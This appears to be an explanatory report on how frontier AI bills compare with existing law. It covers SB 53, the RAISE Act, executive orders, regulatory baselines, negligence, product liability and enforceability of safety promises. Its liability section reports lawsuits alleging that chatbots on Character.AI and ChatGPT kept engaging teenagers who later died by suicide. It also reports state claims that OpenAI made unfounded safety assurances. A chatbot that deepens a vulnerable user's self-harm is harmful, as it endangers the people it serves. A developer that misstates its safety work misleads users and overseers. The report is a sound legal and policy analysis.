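# Comparing frontier AI bills with the law that already applies

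## How a frontier model is released, and which laws exist

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments began working on it seriously in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. As of December 2026, three US states have enacted statutes on frontier models, the European Union has begun to enforce its own rules, and members of Congress have circulated several federal proposals. But consumer law, liability law and export controls already apply to AI companies, and the largest developers were testing their models and publishing safety policies before any legislature required it. A new bill may therefore change much less than its wording suggests, or occasionally more. Judging its effect requires knowing how companies release models and which kinds of legal instrument can apply to a release.

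### Models, developers and deployers

American legislators define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such processors would take about four months.

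The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A company can therefore cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it. Computation is only a stand-in for capability, so California's legislators required the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year from 1 January 2027 and recommend changes.

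The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same number, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). European thresholds are lower, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS, and EU regulators can also designate a smaller model that they consider a systemic risk.

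The developer is whoever trains the model. Under the state laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it can have that status before it has a finished product. Most of the heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

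In ordinary usage, a deployer is a business or public body that uses somebody else's model, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on it. Under the state statutes, it is the developer that "deploys" a model, by letting an outside party use it, modify it, copy it or build it into other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company that gives government testers access to an unreleased model has not deployed it. The bank has no duties under these laws. CSIS notes that California and New York placed obligations only on developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

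### Three routes to users

Most people use frontier models through hosted access. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numerical parameters adjusted in training, on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Anthropic offered Fable 5 this way in 2026. As Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) recount in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic on 12 June that year to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everybody. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5. Because a developer can withdraw a hosted model at any time, officials with legal power over the developer can also cut off access, and deployers who have built products on the model have no say.

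A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of that control. The day after Anthropic's withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a short software licence that permits almost any use. Anyone could download the model and run it on their own hardware. Z.ai can stop distributing the file or release a better version, but it cannot switch off the copies that others hold, and each holder can retrain a copy for purposes Z.ai never intended. One day after the GLM-5.2 release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An order to withdraw a model achieves little once others have copies, so a legislator who wants to influence open releases has to act before publication.

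A developer keeps the most control when it releases a model only to selected partners, because it chooses who gets access, sets the terms by contract and can end the access. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. On a plain reading of the state definitions, a release to selected partners is still a deployment, since use by one third party is enough. Giving a partner the model mainly for evaluation would not count as deployment.

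A developer can also use a model extensively without releasing it. Such internal use is not deployment, but state legislatures have addressed it. Cal OES, California's emergency services agency, already runs an online portal where large developers file summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes.

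### Bills, statutes, rules, orders and agreements

News coverage tends not to distinguish between documents that differ greatly in legal force. A bill is a proposal before a legislature, and it binds nobody. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced one such bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises it as a set of uniform national standards for large developers. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

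Some texts that the press calls bills have not even got that far. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan in June. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft that Senate negotiators were still working on.

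Bills can also change considerably before they become law. According to CSIS, California's senators added a mandatory third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, while New York's legislators began with a similar requirement and dropped it from the signed text. Analyses of those earlier versions describe a requirement that neither law contains.

A bill becomes a statute when the legislature passes it and the governor or president signs it, or when the legislature overrides a veto. A statute binds everyone it describes, and courts enforce it. It can take effect months or years after it is signed. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so it never became law.

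Statutes often authorise an agency to fill in the details, and the agency's rules bind companies much as the statute does, provided the agency stays within the authority it was given. New York's legislature gave rulemaking power to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may add reporting and publication requirements for developers without another vote by the legislature.

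An executive order is an instruction from the president that binds federal agencies. It reaches private companies only indirectly, when an agency uses a power that Congress has already granted or writes conditions into a government contract. The next president can cancel it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

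Trump has since signed his own orders. One, from December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, invites companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to Michigan Public, an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days.

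By June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release. These agreements are voluntary and bind only the developers that signed them, and only to the agreed terms.

The states and the federal government can both make law for AI developers, and a developer has to obey both. Federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also displace state law across a whole subject, which lawyers call preemption. A president cannot do this by executive order alone. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

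### No general licence, but many laws

Developers in the United States generally do not need a licence or other government approval before releasing a model. No federal statute requires it for AI models as a class, and Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its testing scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Michigan Public says any regulation would have to come from Congress, which is right about a federal licensing system but omits the states and the powers that federal agencies already have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export control law, and two of the most capable models in the world went offline.

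Many laws apply to the release of a frontier model, but none generally requires approval first. Consumer protection, product liability and export control laws apply to AI companies as they do to other companies, and the frontier statutes add duties to publish and report information.

The closest things to a precondition for release are filing requirements in New York and Illinois, which resemble company registration more than drug approval. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. The New York State Senate text does not require an official to examine the model or approve its release, and the penalty for failing to file is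 $1,000 a day. Illinois imposes a similar filing condition from the same date.

In China, every AI service must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before it opens to the public, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They date the rules for recommendation algorithms to 2021, for synthetic media to 2022 and for generative AI to 2023. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing numbers, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

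Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want more regulation in the United States, take the 700 filings as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The number supports that, but it doesn't show how rigorous the assessment is, how long it takes or how many applicants fail, and the Chinese system also controls content. The filings are therefore weak evidence of how much a safety licence would burden American developers. The duty applies to public-facing services, so a model that a company uses only in-house would seem to be exempt.

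### The main instruments in December 2026

Effective dates are easy to get wrong because statutes do not always state them. SB 53, for example, has no general commencement clause. Under the default rule in the *California Constitution*, a statute from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period from enactment. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and the 90 days ended on 28 December, so the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Polk gives the same date.

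New York's original RAISE Act was to apply from the ninetieth day after it became law. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 changed this to 1 January 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The disclosure filing and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the safety framework and independent audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

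| Instrument | Kind | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Agency rule | In force | 2023 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Statute (EU regulation) | In force | August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Statute | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| Order on challenging state AI laws | Executive order | In force | December 2025 |
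| Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | In force | 2 June 2026 |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary agreements | In operation | Five developers by June 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Statute | Enacted, not yet applying | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | Enacted, not yet applying | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | Proposed | 23 July 2026 |
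| Senate negotiators' draft | Unfinished draft | Proposed | Press reports of September 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | State bill | Vetoed | September 2024 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Withdrawn | 20 January 2025 |

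## What a baseline is and how to choose one

A bill's effect is the difference between what happens if it passes and what happens if it fails. Only one of these can happen, so anyone who calls a bill sweeping or toothless is assuming something about the world without it, and that assumed world is the baseline. For frontier AI, the baseline includes more than the statutes in force. New York and Illinois have passed laws that do not apply yet, five developers have agreed to government testing that no statute requires, and older laws may cover more or less than anyone expects. Two people can agree on what every clause of a bill means and still differ threefold about its effect because only one of them counts these things.

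### How regulators define it

American agencies have used baselines for decades. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires them to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules before issuing them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews those rules, explains how in a guidance document called Circular A-4. Analysts must compare a proposed rule with a baseline, which is their best assessment of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action". They often call this baseline the no-action case.

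The no-action case is a forecast, so it can differ considerably from the present. Analysts should account for changes in the market, rules that other agencies are making and how well companies comply with existing rules. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice greatly affects the results, OMB advises them to repeat the analysis against each.

OMB's example is a 1998 Environmental Protection Agency rule on the disposal of PCBs, a class of toxic industrial chemicals. The agency's 1979 rule was strict, but officials had since relaxed it in practice, for example by letting ordinary landfills take waste from shredded cars. These changes cut the programme's cost by more than $500 million a year. The agency therefore measured its new rule twice, against the 1979 rule as written and against the rule as officials were applying it just before the revision. Claims about what existing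 law requires of AI developers face the same problem, because the law as written can differ from the law as enforced.

OMB issued Circular A-4 on 17 September 2003 and replaced it on 9 November 2023. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB's director to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), the economist Joseph Cordes confirms that the 2003 version is back. He was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft and would have liked to keep parts of it.

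The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), at George Washington University, compared the draft with the 2003 text and found that the revisers wanted the baseline to worsen over time wherever analysts expect the harm to worsen. Frontier models keep becoming more capable, so a baseline frozen at today's level of risk would probably understate the value of a safety duty in 2029. OMB also asked for a forecast in 2003, so an analyst who follows that text can reach the same result, but the revisers made the point explicit.

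The other difference concerns agency rules that largely repeat a statute. A pre-statute baseline is the world before the legislature acted, so measuring a rule against it counts the statute's effects as well as the rule's own. A post-statute baseline takes the statute as given and counts only the effects of what the agency chose to add. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, OMB recommended the pre-statute baseline for such rules in 2003 and allowed the post-statute one for the parts where the agency has discretion. The 2023 revision was more favourable to the post-statute baseline.

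Analysts may soon face this choice in New York. If the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adds reporting requirements under the RAISE Act, a pre-statute baseline will show the combined effect of the Act and the office's rules. Isolating what the office added requires a post-statute baseline. A critic who judges the office against a pre-statute baseline will blame officials for decisions that legislators made.

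European Commission staff use a similar baseline when they prepare legislation. Their no-policy-change scenario describes how a problem would develop if existing EU and national policies continued and the EU did nothing further. The Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) also covers methods for estimating causal effects, which evaluators need once a law has operated for some years and they have to work out what would have happened without it.

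British officials call a baseline a counterfactual. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks government departments' impact assessments, says in its guidance that a policy's estimated impact is the difference between its costs and benefits and those of the counterfactual. The RPC (2020) also discusses how departments should treat things that businesses already do voluntarily, because the problem had come up in its casework.

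This guidance binds executive bodies but not American legislators. The Congressional Budget Office does compare bills with current law, but mainly to estimate their effects on federal spending and revenue. No one is required to tell Congress how AI developers would behave if a given bill failed.

The choice of baseline may matter more to agencies now than before 2025. In the same order that restored the old Circular, Trump told agencies to name at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to bring the total incremental cost of that year's new rules well below zero. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes that Executive Order 12866 is still in effect but argues that the new requirement effectively replaces its weighing of costs against benefits. Incremental cost is measured from a baseline, so a rule that requires what companies already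 do adds almost no cost if the baseline includes their current practice, but is counted at its full cost if the baseline leaves that practice out.

### Whether existing law is a neutral starting point

The best-known objection to treating existing law as a neutral starting point comes from constitutional law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down an 1895 state law that limited bakery employees to ten hours a day and sixty hours a week. The majority held that the limit violated the liberty of contract, as the libertarian magazine Reason recounts in *Lochner and Liberty*. Critics usually accuse the Court of activism, meaning that it put its own politics in place of the legislature's.

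The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a different diagnosis in "Lochner's Legacy", a 1987 article in the *Columbia Law Review* that David Bernstein (2003) summarises in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. According to Sunstein, the justices went wrong by treating markets under the common law, the judge-made rules of contract, property and injury, as natural and measuring legislation against them. They saw a statute that strengthened the bakers' bargaining position as interference, but did not see the rules that favoured employers as government action at all. But judges had made those rules and courts enforced them, so leaving them alone was also a choice.

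The no-action case always includes the law that already applies. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital cannot recover its losses from the developer. Judges and legislators have in effect decided that the hospital bears those losses. A bill that made the developer liable would shift them to the developer. A liability shield would shift losses the other way if it took away a claim the hospital now has. People who call the first bill a burden and the present arrangement no policy at all overlook the decision to leave the losses with the hospital.

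Bernstein's reply is mostly about history. He denies that the justices of that period used the common law as a fixed baseline, and good evidence supports him. In 1917 the Court upheld New York's workers' compensation law, which replaced common-law suits over workplace injuries with set payments, and the justices wrote that nobody has a vested right to keep a rule of law unchanged. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, makes the related complaint that constitutional theorists draw broad conclusions from a handful of famous cases, while historians read widely. These objections damage Sunstein's account of the 1905 Court much more than his point about baselines, which would hold even if no judge had ever made the mistake.

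A stronger reply is that measuring from existing law does not mean approving of it. Surveyors measure hills from sea level without claiming that the sea is at the right height. Sunstein apparently saw no conflict, since from 2009 to 2012 he ran the OMB office that reviews agencies' analyses under Circular A-4.

His argument does count against the common inference that, because a bill changes the law, its supporters must prove their case and its opponents need prove nothing. There are respectable reasons to favour existing law, because companies and their customers have planned around it and a new rule may cause problems nobody foresaw. But people who favour existing law need to state and defend those reasons, since choosing it as the baseline doesn't establish them.

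### Four candidate baselines

The narrowest possible baseline is the law that officials now enforce. As of December 2026, that includes only one American statute on frontier models, California's SB 53, along with general law such as consumer protection. The main advantage of this baseline is that anyone can check it. But it describes the law on a single date, and a bill introduced today would probably not take effect for a year or more.

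A second baseline adds laws that have been enacted but do not apply yet, such as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. The choice of baseline would matter a great deal for a federal bill that displaced state law. The bill would remove California's duties under either baseline, but under the second it would also remove the Illinois audits, before any developer had gone through one. Enacted law is nearly always the better forecast of future law, though legislators sometimes change it before it applies. New York moved the RAISE Act's starting date, and the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties.

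The third baseline is law plus voluntary practice. Without it, analysts credit a bill with things companies were already doing. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, has graded federal agencies' analyses since 2008. One of its criteria is whether the agency describes the future without federal intervention as well as the present. It also argues that regulation may be unnecessary if consumers and firms respond to a newly discovered problem on their own.

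That argument is fairly strong where the customer suffers the harm, since a business whose AI assistant keeps misinforming its clients can buy another. It is weak where the victims never dealt with the developer, as with the hospital above, because they can't take their business elsewhere. In both cases, it depends on a prediction that companies will continue their current practices. Analysts can hold those practices constant or let them change over time. Some developers have already weakened or dropped safety promises, so analysts who assume constant practice need evidence for it.

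The last candidate is the law as courts and agencies are likely to develop it. This baseline would include rules that New York's new office may write and rulings that judges may make in lawsuits over harm from AI products. It comes closest to OMB's idea of the world without the action. It is also the easiest baseline to slant, because an advocate can assume that the courts will soon settle everything, or that they never will. The remedy is to give a probability and a reason for each forecast, so that anyone who disagrees can change the number and see whether the conclusion changes.

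### Three hard cases

Suppose legislators take up a bill in February that would require safety frameworks, and in March a developer publishes its first one. If analysts include the framework in the baseline, they will find that the bill adds nothing for this developer, even though the bill may be the only reason the framework exists. If they leave it out, they credit the bill with a commitment the developer might have kept even if the bill had failed.

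Whether a developer's promise belongs in the baseline depends on what the developer would do if the bill failed, and that depends on how it fails. After a narrow defeat, the threat of another bill remains, so the developer would probably keep the promise. If Congress barred the states from legislating on the subject and passed nothing itself, that pressure would be gone. A veto may not remove it, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Useful evidence includes the date of the promise, whether the company had done anything similar before the bill appeared, and what it did after earlier bills died.

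Choosing a baseline is harder when courts have not tested a legal power. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes under a 1938 statute. The tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the agency had no such authority. Congress granted it in 2009. Someone analysing a tobacco bill in 1998 could have defended a baseline with or without this authority, and so concluded either that the bill restated an existing power or that it created a new one. Careful reading of the law could not have shown which was right.

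Here too, the baseline should be a probability. If well-informed lawyers think there is a 60% chance that a court would uphold a power, a bill that expressly grants it removes the 40% chance that a court would reject it and avoids years of litigation. The baseline should also include the effect that a power has before any court rules on it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a Commerce Department directive, long before a court could have decided whether the directive was lawful.

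Legislators also face a risk here, because a bill that grants officials a power can undermine their claim that they already had it. In the tobacco case, the justices treated the separate statutes Congress had passed on tobacco as evidence that it had never given the agency the power. Drafters who see this risk add a clause stating that the bill leaves existing authority unchanged.

An executive order included in a baseline may not last. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, as did the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the official guidance on baselines. The order in which Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 lists more than forty other entries in the copy on govinfo, the government's publishing site. Executive Order 12866, however, has been in effect since 1993 under presidents of both parties. Whether an order lasts seems to depend on whether both parties can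 accept it.

A baseline should count an executive order fully while the president who signed it is in office and only partly after that. For example, Executive Order 14409 says companies may submit models for testing before release. If a statute with the same content took effect on 1 January 2027, it would add little until Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changed his mind. If the next president had an even chance of revoking the order at once, the statute would add an average of about a year and a half of testing by the end of 2031, which is half of the roughly three years after the change of president. Congress can repeal a statute too, but that normally takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

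### Sorting a bill's provisions

Once the baseline is settled, an analyst can go through a bill one provision at a time and ask five questions, in this order:

1. Does the provision require something that the law in the baseline already requires? Then it is a restated duty.
2. If not, do the developers it covers already do the thing by choice? Then it is formalised practice.
3. Does it require something that neither law nor common practice required? Then it is a new duty.
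4. Does it give officials or courts a means of enforcement or intervention that they lacked? Then it is a new power.
5. Does it remove or weaken an existing duty or liability? Then it is relief.

Only one of the first three answers can apply to a given requirement on a given developer. Law comes before practice because a developer faces consequences for dropping a legal duty but may face none for dropping a habit. The last two questions apply to every provision regardless of the earlier answers, so one provision can fall into two categories. For example, a clause that repeats an existing duty but lets a state attorney general sue over it for the first time both restates a duty and creates a power, and the new power may matter much more.

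Bills also put several requirements into one sentence, so it helps to separate them. The example below sorts the requirements of an invented bill in an invented country where general law forbids deception, no statute covers frontier models, and some developers publish safety frameworks voluntarily.

| Invented provision | Head | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every large developer must publish a safety framework | Formalised practice and new duty | Some developers already publish one and others do not |
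| A developer must not lie about its framework | Restated duty | General law against deception already forbids it |
| The attorney general may sue a developer that departs from its framework | New power | No official could enforce the framework as such |
| An agency may order a developer to delay a release by 30 days | New power and new duty | Officials gain a means of intervention, and the developer must obey |
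| A developer that follows its framework is not liable for crimes committed with its model | Relief | Victims lose a claim they might have had |

How a provision is classified can change with the baseline. A federal requirement for independent audits would be a new duty when measured against the law that officials enforce in December 2026, but it would largely restate a duty for a developer that Illinois covers when measured against enacted law. The classification can also change with the developer. In the United States, the table's first row would largely restate a duty for large developers, because California's SB 53 already requires them to publish a framework and follow it. A count of new duties is therefore a poor guide to a bill, and one new power to delay a release could outweigh a dozen restated duties.

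### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a bill would require six developers to publish safety frameworks. No law requires this now, but four of them already do it. Each of the four has a 25% chance of stopping each year, and none that stops will start again. The other two will never publish unless the law requires it. If the bill passes, all six will comply.

| Baseline | Publishers after three years without the bill | Publishers with the bill | What the bill adds |
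|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Practice held constant | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Practice that erodes | about 1.7 | 6 | about 4.3 |

The last row follows from multiplying by 0.75 each year. The expected number of publishers falls from 4 to 3 after one year, 2.25 after two and 4 × 0.75³ ≈ 1.69 after three, so the bill adds an average of 6 − 1.69 ≈ 4.31 frameworks. If the developers decide independently, there is about a 3% chance that all four are still publishing after three years and the bill has added only two frameworks. There is about an 11% chance that none is still publishing and the bill has added all six. But a developer may well stop because a competitor has stopped. This would make the extreme outcomes more likely without changing the average, provided each developer's overall risk of stopping stayed at 25% a year.

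Unlike the other two rows, the first row counts the six legal obligations the bill would create where there were none. That count is useful, but six is too high as an estimate of how the bill would change developers' conduct. Few people would predict that all four publishers would take their frameworks down the day the bill failed. A better estimate is between 2 and 4.3, or near that range.

The baseline depends on the assumptions about practice. If the annual chance of stopping were 10% instead of 25%, about 2.9 developers would still be publishing after three years, and the bill would add about 3.1. If the chance of stopping stayed at 25% but developers without a framework also had a 25% chance each year of starting to publish one, about 3.1 would be publishing and the bill would add about 2.9. The baseline can also include a forecast of the law. If there is a 40% chance that a court will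 rule within three years that existing law already obliges all six to publish, the expected number of publishers without the bill is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1.69 ≈ 3.4, and the bill adds about 2.6.

OMB requires analysts to measure benefits and costs against the same baseline because mixing baselines can distort the result. Suppose each framework costs its developer $1 million a year. In the third year, the bill adds six frameworks for $6 million compared with law alone, two for $2 million compared with constant practice, or 4.3 for $4.3 million compared with eroding practice. The cost is $1 million per framework in every case. But a supporter who measures the benefit against law alone and the cost against constant practice gets six frameworks for $2 million, or about $333,000 each. An opponent who does the reverse gets two frameworks for $6 million, or $3 million each, which is nine times the supporter's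 figure for the same bill and the same facts.

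## What general US law already requires of developers

Most of the US law that applies to frontier models comes from statutes and court decisions about other things, such as cars, medicines, advertisements, share offerings and computer break-ins. It contains no computation thresholds, and it is mostly enforced after something has gone wrong. It still belongs in the baseline for comparing frontier AI bills, because a bill requiring developers to take reasonable care adds little if a jury can already make them pay damages for carelessness.

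| Body of law | What the claimant must show | Who can bring the case | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and harm | The injured person or the family | Compensation; punitive damages for the worst conduct |
| Product liability | A defect that caused an injury | Injured users and bystanders | The same |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | A deceptive claim or an unfair practice | The FTC alone | Orders, and penalties for breaking them |
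| State consumer law | Much the same, with local variations | State attorneys general, and often consumers | Injunctions, penalties, refunds or damages |
| Securities law | A materially false or misleading statement to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors | Penalties and damages |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorised access or damage, usually intentional | Prosecutors, and some victims | Prison, fines and damages |

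### Negligence

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is of a kind courts compensate. The judge decides whether there was a duty. The jury usually decides the rest and needs only to find each point more likely true than not.

American courts do not ordinarily hold people responsible for what strangers do, but they make exceptions for those who created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced another car off the road, killing the driver, and California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's network, and the developer's own tests had shown that the model could write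 working attacks, the hospital's lawyers would compare the developer to the station. The developer would answer that almost everyone used the model lawfully and that the criminal made his own choice. Courts do not appear to have settled whether a developer would be liable in such a case.

If a developer has a duty of care, common practice affects what counts as breaching it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, when five developers let CAISI test their models before release, a plaintiff can cite that practice to a jury as evidence that a sixth developer was negligent to refuse. Voluntary practice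 is therefore part of the baseline both as what developers already do and as evidence of what negligence law requires.

Courts generally do not award compensation in negligence cases for purely financial losses, meaning those that do not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property, even when the defendant was obviously careless. In 2019, California's Supreme Court unanimously ruled against local businesses that had sued for income they lost because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Much of the damage from a large cyberattack would also be purely financial.

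The case against a developer also depends on how it released the model. If it hosts the model, it keeps records of what users asked, so a plaintiff can argue that it should have noticed the criminal and cut him off. If it publishes the weights, it has no such records, and the plaintiff would mainly have to attack the decision to publish. The licence for the weights will usually disclaim all liability, but a disclaimer binds only people who accepted it, and the hospital did not.

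### Is a chatbot a product?

In a product liability case, the plaintiff generally does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Product liability covers products that were not built as designed, unsafe designs, and inadequate warnings. For unsafe designs, many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court instead held that once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

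All this applies only to products, and courts have long hesitated to call information a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. A chatbot looks like a product because it is designed software, but it harms people mainly through words.

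*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on this question. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented personalities. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the claims for negligence, product liability and deceptive practices. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

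In that ruling, the judge decided only whether the claims could go forward if everything Garcia alleged was true. The ruling does not bind other judges. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury heard the evidence.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions under California law. Adam Raine was sixteen when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he breached its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him many times to seek help.

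Other families have since sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three more negligence suits in October, one over the death of fifteen-year-old Mathias Habib of Lebanon. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the group had already filed a dozen such complaints in California, and that the state's courts have combined many of them in one coordinated proceeding. That should make the rulings more consistent, and probably more influential. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, it was still an open question on 1 December 2026 whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

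### How a safety promise becomes enforceable

No federal law requires a developer to publish a safety policy, but a developer that publishes one and doesn't follow it can face consequences under several kinds of law.

The FTC Act bans deceptive practices. Under a policy the agency adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. It used the ban to build much of American privacy law, by holding companies to their own privacy policies. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

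A company's first broken promise tends to cost it much less than later ones. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not use its usual route to court to recover money for consumers, so an initial case often ends with only an order to stop the conduct. Consumers also cannot sue under the FTC Act.

State law fills part of that gap. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They cite its assurances to parents, its description of its product as trustworthy and reliable, and the age rating it claimed for its app. They also cite a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which they say it never fulfilled.

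The last example is the closest to the promises in a safety framework, because it concerns how the company would conduct research and ordinary users could not check it. If a court accepts that such a pledge can deceive consumers, much of what developers publish about their internal safety work becomes enforceable in that state. But a judge may well decide that parents choosing a chatbot do not consider research budgets, in which case the pledge isn't material and this part of the claim fails.

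Investors have a stronger argument that such promises matter to them. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, an investor must show a material misstatement, intent or recklessness, reliance and a resulting loss. The Securities Act of 1933 is stricter on companies selling shares to the public. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, buyers can recover from the company without proving that anyone meant to mislead them.

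Securities disclosure law now applies directly to a frontier developer, because Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on 10 November 2026. In it, the company warned that harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Investors would struggle to claim later that they were not told of this risk. But the warning may also hurt the company, because other plaintiffs can quote it to show that the danger was foreseeable.

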